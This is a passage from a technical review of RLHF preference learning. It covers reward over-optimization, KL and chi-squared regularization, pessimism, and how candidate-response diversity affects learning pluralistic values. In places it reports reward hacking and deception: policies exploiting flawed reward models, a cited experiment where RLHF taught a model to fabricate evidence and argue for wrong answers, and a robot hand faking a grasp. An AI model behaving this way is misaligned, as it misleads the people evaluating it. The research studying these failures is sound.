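$$s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

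If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true reward, 80% of the apparent gain is real. More optimization still helps in this case, but by less than the score suggests. For true quality to fall, the errors have to get worse as the policy moves away from the data. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. Longer answers may be better throughout the dataset, and the reward model may keep giving them higher scores well past the point where the extra length helps.

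More comparisons from the same source don't necessarily prevent this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that a reward model too simple to represent human judgment exactly can stay wrong even with unlimited data. For example, the true reward of an answer with $s$ specific details might be $s - s^2/10$, which peaks at 5 details, while the reward model can only fit a straight line. The best line has a slope of $+0.8$ if the stored answers have between 0 and 2 details, but $-0.6$ if they have between 7 and 9. A policy that follows the first line will keep adding details indefinitely, and by 10 details its answers are no better than answers with none.

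### Measuring over-optimization

Reward over-optimization occurs when training raises the learned reward while lowering the true one. Measuring it would take an enormous number of human labels, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

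They tried two kinds of optimization. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}$ as the distance from the starting policy, the gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

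The constants $a$ and $b$ differ for each method and proxy. Under best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to its starting value at $e$ times that distance. The experimenters chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it accurately predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

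Larger proxies had smaller values of $b$, so developers could optimize against them for longer before the gold score fell. More data also helped, but proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on the same comparisons four times gave no benefit, while using four times as many comparisons helped substantially. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the experiment produced no explicit law for dataset size and that later work found the same rise and fall in methods that train the policy without a reward model.

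This is strong evidence about shifts in responses, because the gold score is known for every answer and nothing else changes. For the same reason, it is little evidence about diverse values, since the gold model's scores are consistent and fixed, while people in a group disagree with each other and change their minds. Gao and colleagues also warn that real labels can differ from what people actually want, which would add another source of over-optimization.

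### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites an experiment in which replacing some words in the responses with random ones cut a reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to 65.69%. Random words only roughly approximate what a trained policy writes, though. The survey also cites a finding that the rewards implied by DPO transfer to another model's responses even less well than those of separate reward models, with accuracy falling by up to 7%.

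*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracked a full training run on medical questions, with rewards based on rubrics (lists of criteria for grading an answer). The gold score came from HealthBench-Hard, a set of questions outside the training distribution, so the test combined a shift in prompts with a shift in responses. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, while the training score kept rising to 72%. By step 600, the gap between the two scores had grown from 29 to 44 points, which puts the gold score at about 28%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

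Other reward models have held up well. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on tasks with answer keys and checked all 25,600 of its answers against the key. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps, so the policy never learned to inflate it. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) tested a frozen scoring model on answers from changing policies. The model ranked better answers above worse ones about equally well throughout all but one run, where its ranking accuracy fell from 0.968 to 0.932 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). In that run the policy had almost stopped finishing its answers. But even in healthy runs, the best cutoff between good and bad scores moved between 0.33 and 0.64, so the same score can indicate a different level of quality as the policy changes, even if the ranking stays accurate.

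Distribution shift therefore doesn't always ruin a reward model. But these encouraging results come from settings where the experimenters could check each score against a known outcome. We have no such outcome for whether an answer suits a particular person's values, so I expect reward models to generalize less reliably there.

### Why a small KL divergence is weak protection

The vinegar example showed that a policy can have a small KL divergence and still give a rare response a huge probability ratio. The KL penalty barely discourages this, because it depends on the ratio's logarithm. Suppose the reference policy gives a dangerous answer one chance in 100 million, and training raises this to 1%, taking the probability evenly from everything else. The ratio is now a million, but the KL divergence is only

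$$0.01\,\ln(10^{6}) + 0.99\,\ln(0.99) \approx 0.138 - 0.010 \approx 0.13 \text{ nats}$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. For comparison, drawing two answers and keeping the better one moves a policy by 0.19 nats. With $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is about 0.013 points of reward, so the change increases the reward after the penalty if the reward model overrates the dangerous answer by as little as 1.3 points.

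The penalty caps the optimal policy's ratios at $e^{R/\beta}$ for rewards between 0 and $R$, but a $\beta$ large enough to make that cap useful also blocks real improvements. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping training early, since the gold score at any KL divergence was the same with or without it. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Ensembles and pessimism

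A reward ensemble is a set of reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points. Developers score each response by the lowest of the models' scores, or by the average minus a multiple of the spread. Suppose three models give a familiar answer 5, 5 and 5, and a strange one 9, 6 and 3. The strange answer has the higher average, but the lowest-score rule picks the familiar one. An ensemble takes several times as much computing as a single model, and it can still fail because the models can share an error. If the data led all three to score apologies too highly by the same amount, the spread would not reveal the error and the penalty for it would be zero.

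Disagreement within an ensemble is also an unreliable sign that a response is unfamiliar. In *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), DPO policies trained with a larger $\beta$ wrote responses closer to the reward models' training data, yet the ensemble's uncertainty about them was higher. The paper suggests this is because these policies produced less varied responses.

Pessimism treats uncertainty more systematically. Zhan and colleagues first fit a reward model, then keep the set $\mathcal{R}$ of all reward functions that explain the choices almost as well. They judge each policy by the least favorable function in that set and pick the policy that does best:

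$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu_{\text{base}}}[r(x,y)]\Big).$$

Suppose the data show that a detailed answer is 1.8 to 2.2 points better than the baseline, while an answer that nobody compared could be anywhere from 5 points worse to 6 points better. An optimizer that ranks answers by its best estimates may choose the uncompared answer, while a pessimistic one ranks them by their worst cases and chooses the detailed answer.

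Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that a pessimistic policy can outperform a greedy one, which picks the response with the highest fitted reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features and that the data cover the best policy well enough. The pessimistic policy's shortfall then shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$ as the number of comparisons $n$ grows, while the greedy policy can lose at least 0.1 in expected reward however large $n$ is. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' result that an ordinary reward model is enough, because their policy has a KL penalty and the greedy policy here doesn't.

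Pessimism's main drawback is that it passes over good responses when there is little evidence for them. Its guarantees also require that the model can represent the true reward, and Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that finding the best worst case is computationally hard in general. They suggest an approximation that turns the constraint into a penalty. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses a simpler version for best-of-$n$ sampling, subtracting a penalty from the scores of atypical responses. This works if the penalty is small for typical responses and large for atypical ones, which requires telling the two apart.

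### Chi-squared regularization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, get pessimism from a small change to DPO. Where DPO uses the logarithm of the probability ratio $z = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, their method, χPO, uses $z + \log z$. This adds a penalty on the average ratio itself,

$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

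which equals the chi-squared divergence up to scaling and a constant. For the policy that gives the dangerous answer 1% of the time, $C^\pi$ is about 10,000, although the KL divergence is 0.13. The optimal policy can now make a response at most about $1 + R/\beta$ times as likely as before. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that is roughly 11 times, compared with 22,000 under the KL penalty alone.

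In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a safe answer with a reward of 0.5 makes up half of the reference policy's responses. Two rare answers, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0, each appear once in 20,000 responses. With 10,000 comparisons, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, and the reward model may then get them the wrong way round. If it does, DPO with $\beta = 0.01$ gives the zero-reward answer almost all the time, while χPO with the same $\beta$ gives it about 0.24% of the time. DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ would also do reasonably well, at about 1.5%, but Huang and colleagues construct a harder case where DPO fails for every choice of $\beta$.

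Their theorem bounds χPO's shortfall against any comparison policy $\pi^*$, up to constants, by

$$\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}\varepsilon^2} \;+\; \beta\, C^{\pi^*} \;+\; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta},$$

where $\varepsilon^2$ is the squared error in reward gaps on the stored pairs. The data only have to cover the comparison policy. The theorem assumes the Bradley-Terry model, responses from the reference policy, bounded implicit rewards, and a model able to represent the optimal policy. The best $\beta$ depends on $C^{\pi^*}$, which developers don't know. Choosing $\beta$ without that knowledge weakens the guarantee by a factor of $\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}$, or 10 if $C^{\pi^*} = 100$.

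Huang and colleagues also trained a model with a billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4o compare its summaries with a baseline:

| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

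The difference is not significant with the standard settings in the first row. With bad settings, χPO's performance drops much less, although it still drops with four passes at $\beta = 0.05$.

The guarantee requires a single reward function. Huang and colleagues prove that if preferences can be circular, no algorithm can guarantee a good result from data that cover only the best policy, even when there are only two possible preference models. This matters for diverse values because majority preferences can be circular even when each person's preferences are consistent.

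### Reweighting and mismatched datasets

Instead of restraining the policy, developers can refit the reward model to suit it. Ackermann and colleagues give more weight to stored comparisons that the current policy would be likely to produce:

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

With enough data, this method gives the best available reward model for the current policy's responses without any new labels. It reportedly beat standard RLHF and DPO on summarization and chatbot tasks. However, it is unstable because each comparison's weight is the product of two ratios. If both responses in a comparison have become 1,000 times as likely, that comparison gets a weight of one million. Developers also have to refit the reward model repeatedly as the policy changes, and the method doesn't guarantee that training will reach the best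 policy.

Another mismatch arises when developers fit a reward to a small labeled dataset and then use it to score a much larger unlabeled one. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang et al., 2024) illustrates this with a gamble that succeeds 10% of the time and does harm the other 90%. If the labeled examples happen to include too many wins, an ordinary reward model attributes the good outcomes to the decision to gamble rather than to luck. Over 500 runs, ordinary models predicted every label correctly but overrated the gamble in almost half of the runs.

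Hindsight Preference Learning makes the reward of each action depend on what happened next, then averages that reward over the outcomes typical in the unlabeled data. This requires a large unlabeled dataset and an extra model to represent future outcomes. The evidence for the method is experimental and comes from simulated control tasks, where it usually did better than the alternatives. On one pen-handling task, it scored 70.9, against 14.1 for the ordinary method. None of the tasks involved language. A similar problem could arise in conversations, where a labeler may reward a reckless guess because it happened to be right, but applying the method there is still speculative.

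### Caution and under-represented groups

Zhu and colleagues describe pessimism as discounting responses that are less represented in the data, which may include responses that a small group values. Suppose an answer popular with the majority has an estimated reward of 1.0 from 10,000 comparisons, and an answer suited to a minority's questions has an estimated reward of 1.2 from 100. If the penalty for uncertainty is $3/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, the penalized scores are 0.97 and 0.90, so the majority's answer wins despite its lower estimated reward.

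Chi-squared regularization can have the same effect when the reference policy rarely produces what a group wants. Suppose the reference policy produces a response once in 10,000 samples, and that response really is 1 point better than everything else. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy under the KL penalty produces it 69% of the time. The optimal policy under χPO produces it only about 0.09% of the time, because the limit that keeps out dangerous answers also applies to this response.

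This is an inference, because the theorems all assume one reward function and the summarization experiment used one AI judge, so neither can show how caution affects different groups. Caution could also protect a minority, since a reward model with little data about a group may learn a caricature of what its members want. Collecting more comparisons on the relevant responses would reduce the penalty, but a developer first has to notice that they are missing.

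### Changing people and changing values

The repairs for a fixed dataset don't address shifts in people or time. In Ackermann and colleagues' weights, the probability of the human choice cancels from the numerator and denominator because they assume that people judge the same way throughout. If annotators chose the detailed answer 80% of the time and users would choose it 40% of the time, the weight for that choice should include a factor of $0.4/0.8$, but the stored data don't contain the users' rate. Pessimism doesn't help either, because 10,000 annotator choices leave little uncertainty about what annotators prefer.

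When values change after collection, developers can ask people to judge the old response pairs again. This updates the labels without requiring new responses, but it only helps if the old pairs include the choices people now care about.

Distribution shift is harder to handle when the system itself changes what people prefer. Suppose 60% of users initially prefer a detailed answer, and after a year with an assistant that always gives detail, 80% do. The Bradley-Terry reward gap rises from 0.41 to 1.39. Users may have learned that detail is useful, or may just have got used to it. The comparisons would look the same either way. Developers have to decide whether to follow the earlier preferences, the later ones, or those that users would endorse if they understood how they had changed.

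If users' preferences change, a static dataset keeps the earlier ones. Collecting fresh labels from the same users could also create a bad incentive for the policy to make them easier to please. A static dataset avoids this because a frozen reward model gives the policy no extra reward for changing users in that way.

But a frozen reward doesn't stop a policy from misleading people. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which RLHF raised human evaluators' ratings by 9.4 while a more reliable measure of performance fell by 1.8. The model had learned to fabricate evidence and argue consistently for wrong answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton mention an earlier case, in which a robotic hand learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The people in these cases made mistakes without changing their values, but a dataset collected from them afterwards would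 record the mistakes as preferences.

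## Value differences that the candidate responses never show

A choice between two answers reveals a preference about a value only if the answers differ in that value. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes two groups of users who tell a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." One group would welcome a reply that draws on their faith, and the other would prefer a secular reply about healing taking time. If the model that writes the candidates produces only secular replies, labelers will be choosing between, for example, advice to rest and advice to call a friend. Even ten thousand labelers' choices would show only which advice is more popular, not how many of them wanted a mention of faith.

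The Bradley-Terry model makes this precise. Let $v(x,y)$ be how religious a reply is, from 0 to 1, and let $\theta_j$ be how much person $j$ wants that, with a negative number for someone who dislikes it. Let $q(x,y)$ stand for everything people agree on, such as clarity. If person $j$'s reward is $q(x,y) + \theta_j\,v(x,y)$, then

$$P_j(y_1\succ y_2\mid x) = \sigma\Big(q(x,y_1)-q(x,y_2) + \theta_j\,\big[v(x,y_1)-v(x,y_2)\big]\Big).$$

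When both replies are secular, the term in square brackets is zero, so $\theta_j$ has no effect on the choice. For example, a religious person with $\theta = 2$ picks a religious reply over an equally clear secular one 88% of the time, while an atheist with $\theta = -2$ does so 12% of the time. If both replies are secular and one is clearer by 1 point, both people pick the clearer one 73% of the time.

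Small differences help, but only slowly. If the gap in $q$ is already known, the standard error of an estimate of $\theta_j$ after $n$ comparisons is about

$$\frac{1}{|\Delta v|\,\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}},$$

where $\Delta v$ is the difference in $v$ within each pair and $p$ is the chance of choosing the first reply. With $p = 0.5$ and $\Delta v = 1$, 100 comparisons give a standard error of 0.2. With $\Delta v = 0.1$, the same precision takes 10,000. With $\Delta v = 0$, no number of comparisons is enough.

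Whether a dataset covers a value difference depends on which candidates labelers see together, so including religious replies isn't enough if they are only compared with each other. But even if no candidate reply to a given message is religious, a model might still learn the preference from comparisons on other prompts, as long as it generalizes correctly. If the religious replies are all longer than the secular ones, labelers' choices will mix preferences about religion with preferences about length.

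### What people want and what models write

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, measured how much language models' default answers differ along two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, which emphasize religion, family ties and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, which emphasize reason and individual choice. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which prioritize autonomy, tolerance and a say in decisions.

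Zhang and colleagues used a smaller study to help choose the dimensions. About 200 people in each of five countries evaluated sets of answers, and anyone who liked none of them could describe a better one. These two dimensions separated people's preferences most clearly, so the main survey used them for 70% of its prompts.

The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people for that survey, with a nationally representative sample of 3,000 in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The 60 prompts were everyday requests, such as help talking to one's mother or a headline for a travel blog. Each person saw 20 of them, in a local language, with four answers to choose from. Two answers leaned toward opposite ends of a value dimension, one was balanced, and one was the default answer from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta.

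Zhang and colleagues scored secular-rational or self-expression choices as 1, balanced choices as 0.5, and traditional or survival choices as 0, then averaged each person's scores. In every country most people were near the middle, but a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values. The distributions were similar across countries, possibly because the prompts were everyday requests rather than questions about God or abortion. For requests like these, most of the disagreement is between people in the same country, so recruiting labelers from more countries won't necessarily add much.

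Next, 21 language models answered the same prompts, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more or less secular-rational (or self-expressive) than the balanced one. In English, almost every model's answers were, on average, both secular-rational and self-expressive. These averages matched only 41% of the human preference scores.

To get the 41%, Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model score on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. This measures how much of the human range the models occupy, so the other 59% don't necessarily dislike what models write. People chose the default Llama answer 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. The main analysis leaves those choices out. Including them shifts the scores toward self-expression, but many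 people remain on the survival side, and the split between traditional and secular-rational stays balanced. The default may also have had an advantage unrelated to values, since its prompt only asked for a short answer, while the other three answers came from a prompt that asked for different perspectives, so they might have read as slanted.

Answers in French, Italian and Portuguese leaned the same way as those in English, but less uniformly. Some models' answers in Hindi shifted toward traditional and survival values. When asked to introduce a paper on Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 8B emphasized civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but free access and saving time in Hindi. The same model can evidently express different values, even if it rarely does so by default in English.

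### Asking for different answers

Labelers usually see at most four candidate responses, which developers usually draw independently. When Zhang and colleagues drew sets of four answers this way, only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% included a survival-oriented one, averaged across models.

Drawing more answers is an inefficient fix. If a model is equally likely to write a traditional answer to every prompt, then having one in 15% of sets means that about 4% of answers are traditional. Raising the share of sets to 60% would take about 23 answers per prompt, which is too many to expect people to compare, and it would take more if the rate varies between prompts. Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, didn't reliably help either, because a model can vary its wording a lot while expressing the same values.

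Zhang and colleagues instead asked one model to write all four answers together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer to 53%, although the instruction named neither. They call this method negatively correlated sampling, because each answer makes another of the same kind less likely in the set.

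Their examples include the message "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" Four independent answers from GPT-4o all began "Of course!" and asked some version of what was on the user's mind, so a choice among them would mostly reflect a preference about phrasing. When GPT-4o wrote four answers together, one treated procrastination as a sign that the user needed a break, one offered to talk through the task, one suggested trying the task for five minutes, and one defended slowing down as valuable in itself. A choice among these would reveal something about how the user weighs work against rest.

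One sentence of prompting produced this large improvement, but 40% of the sets still had no traditional answer and 47% had no survival-oriented one.

### Do models learn more from contrasting answers?

Better coverage helps only if training can use it, which Zhang and colleagues tested with prompts from PRISM, which they consider the most diverse open preference dataset before their own. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people held with 21 language models. Participants wrote their own prompts, and the instructions for many conversations asked them to choose a topic that reflected their values or one on which people around them would disagree. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

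PRISM therefore has varied people, varied models and contentious topics. Its candidates become less varied as a conversation goes on, because the model with the highest rating supplies both answers in every later turn. Kirk and colleagues report that these pairs were more alike in style and content, and that their ratings were closer together. Zhang and colleagues used only the opening turns, with 5,463 prompts for training and 608 for testing. They built three datasets on the same prompts:

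- four independent answers from Llama 3.3 70B,
- the original PRISM answers, drawn independently from 21 models,
- four answers that Llama 3.3 70B wrote together, using negatively correlated sampling.

For each of the four values, a GPT-4o judge picked the answer in each set that best expressed that value, and these choices replaced the human ratings. This isolates the effect of the candidates, because the judge applies one rule throughout and the labels don't reflect disagreement between people or who the labelers were. If a set contains four equally secular answers, even a judge looking only for traditional values has to choose arbitrarily.

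Zhang and colleagues then tried four ways of learning from the labels, on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Prompt steering put ten prompts and their chosen answers in the model's instructions. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the chosen answers. The other two methods started from the fine-tuned model and applied either DPO or GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each new answer relative to others for the same prompt. The same judge compared the resulting models with the originals. A win rate of 50% means training had no effect on the target value.

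These are the win rates for DPO, with the smaller model first:

| Target value | One model, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers | One model, negatively correlated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53%, 51% | 53%, 52% | 70%, 64% |
| Traditional | 49%, 50% | 56%, 53% | 81%, 82% |
| Self-expression | 68%, 59% | 63%, 62% | 96%, 87% |
| Survival | 51%, 58% | 62%, 60% | 81%, 85% |

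Zhang and colleagues summarize the fine-tuning results as a rise in win rates from close to chance to around 70–90%, but the full results vary more. Across the three fine-tuning methods, independent answers gave win rates between 43% and 68%, so training on them sometimes had a modest effect. Negatively correlated answers gave between 55% and 96%, but never more than 70% for the secular-rational target, probably because the original models already leaned that way. Prompt steering gained much less on most targets. When it steered the smaller model toward survival values, negatively correlated answers did worse (43%) than PRISM's own (49%), the only one of 32 comparisons with PRISM's answers in which PRISM's did better.

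Adding 20 more models helped much less than asking one model for different answers. There was a gain for self-expression even though ordinary sampling already produced plenty of self-expressive answers. Those answers tended to appear next to one another, which left little to learn from comparing them.

The reinforcement learning runs are harder to interpret because the KL penalty $\beta$ varied. Some models collapsed into refusals, and Zhang and colleagues raised $\beta$ to prevent this, mostly for the independently sampled datasets. The stronger penalty could itself have lowered the win rates. But the pattern persists where the penalties match. With $\beta = 0.1$ and traditional values as the target, the smaller model's win rate was 51% with independent answers from one model and 83% with negatively correlated ones.

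Using one AI judge for both labeling and evaluation casts more doubt on the success than on the failure. On 120 comparisons that the experimenters labeled by hand, the judge matched their labels 85.8% of the time for traditional against secular-rational values and 78.3% for survival against self-expression. If the judge mistook any mention of family for a traditional outlook, a model could get a high win rate by learning to mention family, without becoming more traditional in any sense that people would recognize. This problem doesn't explain the failure, because the models trained on independent answers largely failed to learn even the judge's own rule, and human labels would hardly have made learning easier.

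Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their positive result is the weaker of the two, since they tested only two broad dimensions and people disagree about far more than that. The targets were also extreme, because each model learned to push toward one end of a dimension, whereas most people in the survey were near the middle. We don't yet know whether contrasting candidates also help a model learn moderate or mixed preferences. The win rate also doesn't measure helpfulness, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the most traditional model was still a good assistant.

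### Auditing a dataset for value differences

Developers could check for this problem before they pay for labels, but the check has to look at differences within pairs. Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, took a different approach. They classified 6,501 items from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, under seven headings:

| Heading | Share of items |
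|---|---|
| Information seeking | 37.0% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.7% |
| Duty and accountability | 9.5% |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.6% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.1% |
| Well-being and peace | 5.9% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.1% |

Five researchers did the labeling, and they agreed closely on a trial set of 200 items (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). Obi and colleagues conclude that the dataset favors information over prosocial and democratic values.

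The examples suggest that the headings mostly describe topics. A question about where to get a flu vaccination is filed under information seeking, one about which branch of the military is largest under wisdom and knowledge, and one about buying a slave under justice. These headings don't indicate whether the two candidate answers took different positions. If half the prompts in a dataset had two religious answers and the other half had two secular ones, a count of values would be perfectly balanced, but no comparison could show whether people prefer religious or secular answers.

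Obi and colleagues also trained a classifier and ran it separately on the preferred and rejected answers. Justice and rights made up 1.76% of both, while wisdom and knowledge made up 33.84% of the preferred items and 33.71% of the rejected ones. These similar totals don't prove that the pairs contain no value contrasts, since contrasts in opposite directions could cancel out. The classifier's 128-token limit may also explain the similarity. The two items in an HH-RLHF pair share the whole conversation up to the final answer, so for longer conversations the classifier probably processed much the same text twice.

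Topic counts still help show which topics have little data to learn from. If 1.76% of HH-RLHF's roughly 169,000 comparisons concern justice and rights, that is about 3,000 comparisons, and only those whose answers really differ can teach a model what people prefer.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) examines differences within pairs. It distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure, which depend on how its paired answers differ, from the preferences labelers actually express. The method converts each answer into a numerical representation and subtracts one from the other. A small neural network then breaks the difference into 32 recurring features, about four of which are active in any given pair, and a language model describes each feature in words. None of these steps requires labels, so a developer can run them on candidate responses before hiring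 labelers.

PRISM's pairs differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. On abortion, for example, one answer might give substantive information while the other declined to. In Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues built with negatively correlated sampling, the pairs differed more in content and values, such as whether an answer mentioned the environment or social justice. Participants in both projects had the same instruction to start conversations about their values, so Movva and colleagues attribute the difference to how the candidate responses were produced. That seems right, although Smitha Milli is an author of both their paper and the Community Alignment paper.

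Once people have labeled the responses, the same features can be used to see what they chose. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasized sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, after adjusting for length. A dataset whose candidates never differed on sustainability could not have recorded this. The labelers may still have cared about the environment. An answer that brings sustainability into a request for restaurant tips may lose because it strays from the question, and Movva and colleagues caution that their features may not have caused the choices.

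*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) gives more evidence that standard datasets lack value contrasts. The researchers used GPT-4o to classify answers as supporting, neutral or opposing on topics such as immigration. Preferred and rejected answers mostly took similar stances in both HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, a popular dataset with AI labels. Training on these datasets usually changed a model's own stances little. One of the exceptions was training on UltraFeedback with the SimPO algorithm, which raised the share of supportive answers on climate change by 27 percentage points.

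Bhatia and colleagues then created this contrast deliberately by generating one supporting and one opposing answer for each of 9,453 prompts. When the supporting answer was always the preferred one, DPO raised a model's support on immigration by 53 points. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm traditionally used in RLHF, had almost no effect with the same data, which they attribute to its KL penalty. Weakening the penalty allowed larger shifts. So contrasting pairs may be necessary for learning a value preference, but they don't guarantee it.

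### Who compared the answers

Contrasting candidates reveal only the values of the people who compare them. The three human datasets differ a great deal in this respect:

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Origin of annotators | Not broken down | Born in 75 countries | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
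| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Typical (median) comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Records who chose what | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prompts with at least 10 annotators | None | None | 2,582 |

Most of the HH-RLHF labels came from 28 of the 115 annotators. Even if the candidate responses differed on every relevant value, the dataset would mainly reflect the preferences of those 28 people.

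PRISM has a much wider range of people, including samples matched to the census in Britain and the United States. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that it still skews White, Western and educated, and that everyone in it speaks English. Each participant wrote their own prompts, so two people almost never judged the same answers. If a religious participant and a secular one choose differently, the reason may be their values or the different answers they saw.

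Community Alignment addresses this with its 2,582 shared prompts, which make disagreement over identical answers visible. If training then merges the choices into one reward, that disagreement is lost. The annotators also aren't representative of their five countries. Among the Indian annotators, 69% were men and 74% were under 35. About 77% of the Americans had at least a degree. All annotators needed some English to follow the instructions, and people over 55 had so much trouble with the software that some needed help by video call. Zhang and colleagues selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance it on education.

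In the PRISM experiment, replacing PRISM's answers while keeping its prompts made a large difference, which shows that diverse annotators can't make up for uniform candidates. Good candidates can't make up for a narrow group of annotators either. A team with a limited budget should probably fix the candidates first, because a better prompt costs almost nothing and recruiting another thousand people is expensive.

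### Contrasting candidates in a fixed dataset

Community Alignment is itself a static preference dataset. In the first turn of each conversation, labelers saw three answers that Llama 3.3 70B had written together and one default answer, and in later turns they saw four written together. The remedy for missing value differences is therefore better candidate design, which doesn't require collecting labels during training. Fresh labels might not even help on their own. If the policy in training writes only secular replies to grieving users, new labelers will face the same uninformative choice as the old ones. (Deciding which comparisons are worth a labeler's time is a separate problem.)

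If a religious reply is added after people have labeled a set of secular ones, it is useless until someone compares it with the others.

Relying on one model to imagine the alternatives also has limits. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) tested how well a language model can work out a group's opinions without human labels, by searching for the set of answers that fit together best. On average, this worked as well as giving the model real survey answers as examples, but the benefit varied by country. Predictions improved substantially for Turkey and Jordan, showed no significant gain for Nigeria and Russia, and got worse for Brazil. The task was to predict survey answers rather than write candidates, but a model that misjudges what Nigerians think will presumably also write poor candidates for them, so labelers would be choosing between a familiar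 answer and a distorted version of Nigerian views.

One way around this is to write candidate responses based on values people have already reported. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, took answers to a large values survey from 100 people in each of 20 countries. For each person, they used language models to write realistic dilemmas and two responses to each, one that fit the person's survey answers and one that took a contrasting position. This produced about 500,000 pairs, each with a built-in value difference. However, nobody chose between the responses. The preferences are inferred from the survey, so they could be wrong about which response a person would have liked.

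Building value differences into the candidate responses also means deciding which positions deserve a response. If a survey respondent considered bribery justifiable, or thought men had more right to a job than women, PLURAL contains responses defending that view. By design, the dataset reproduces the survey faithfully and leaves decisions about which positions to exclude to whoever trains on it.

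Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues compared PLURAL and Community Alignment by training country-specific models with DPO and measuring how closely their answers matched each country's cultural profile from GLOBE, a study of managers in 62 societies. Training on PLURAL reduced the error by 15.7% to 27.7% in the five countries tested. Training on Community Alignment improved the match moderately for India and not at all for Brazil. This is only weak evidence against Community Alignment, because a national average is a poor target for a dataset built around disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues found that people's preferences on everyday prompts differ mostly within countries.

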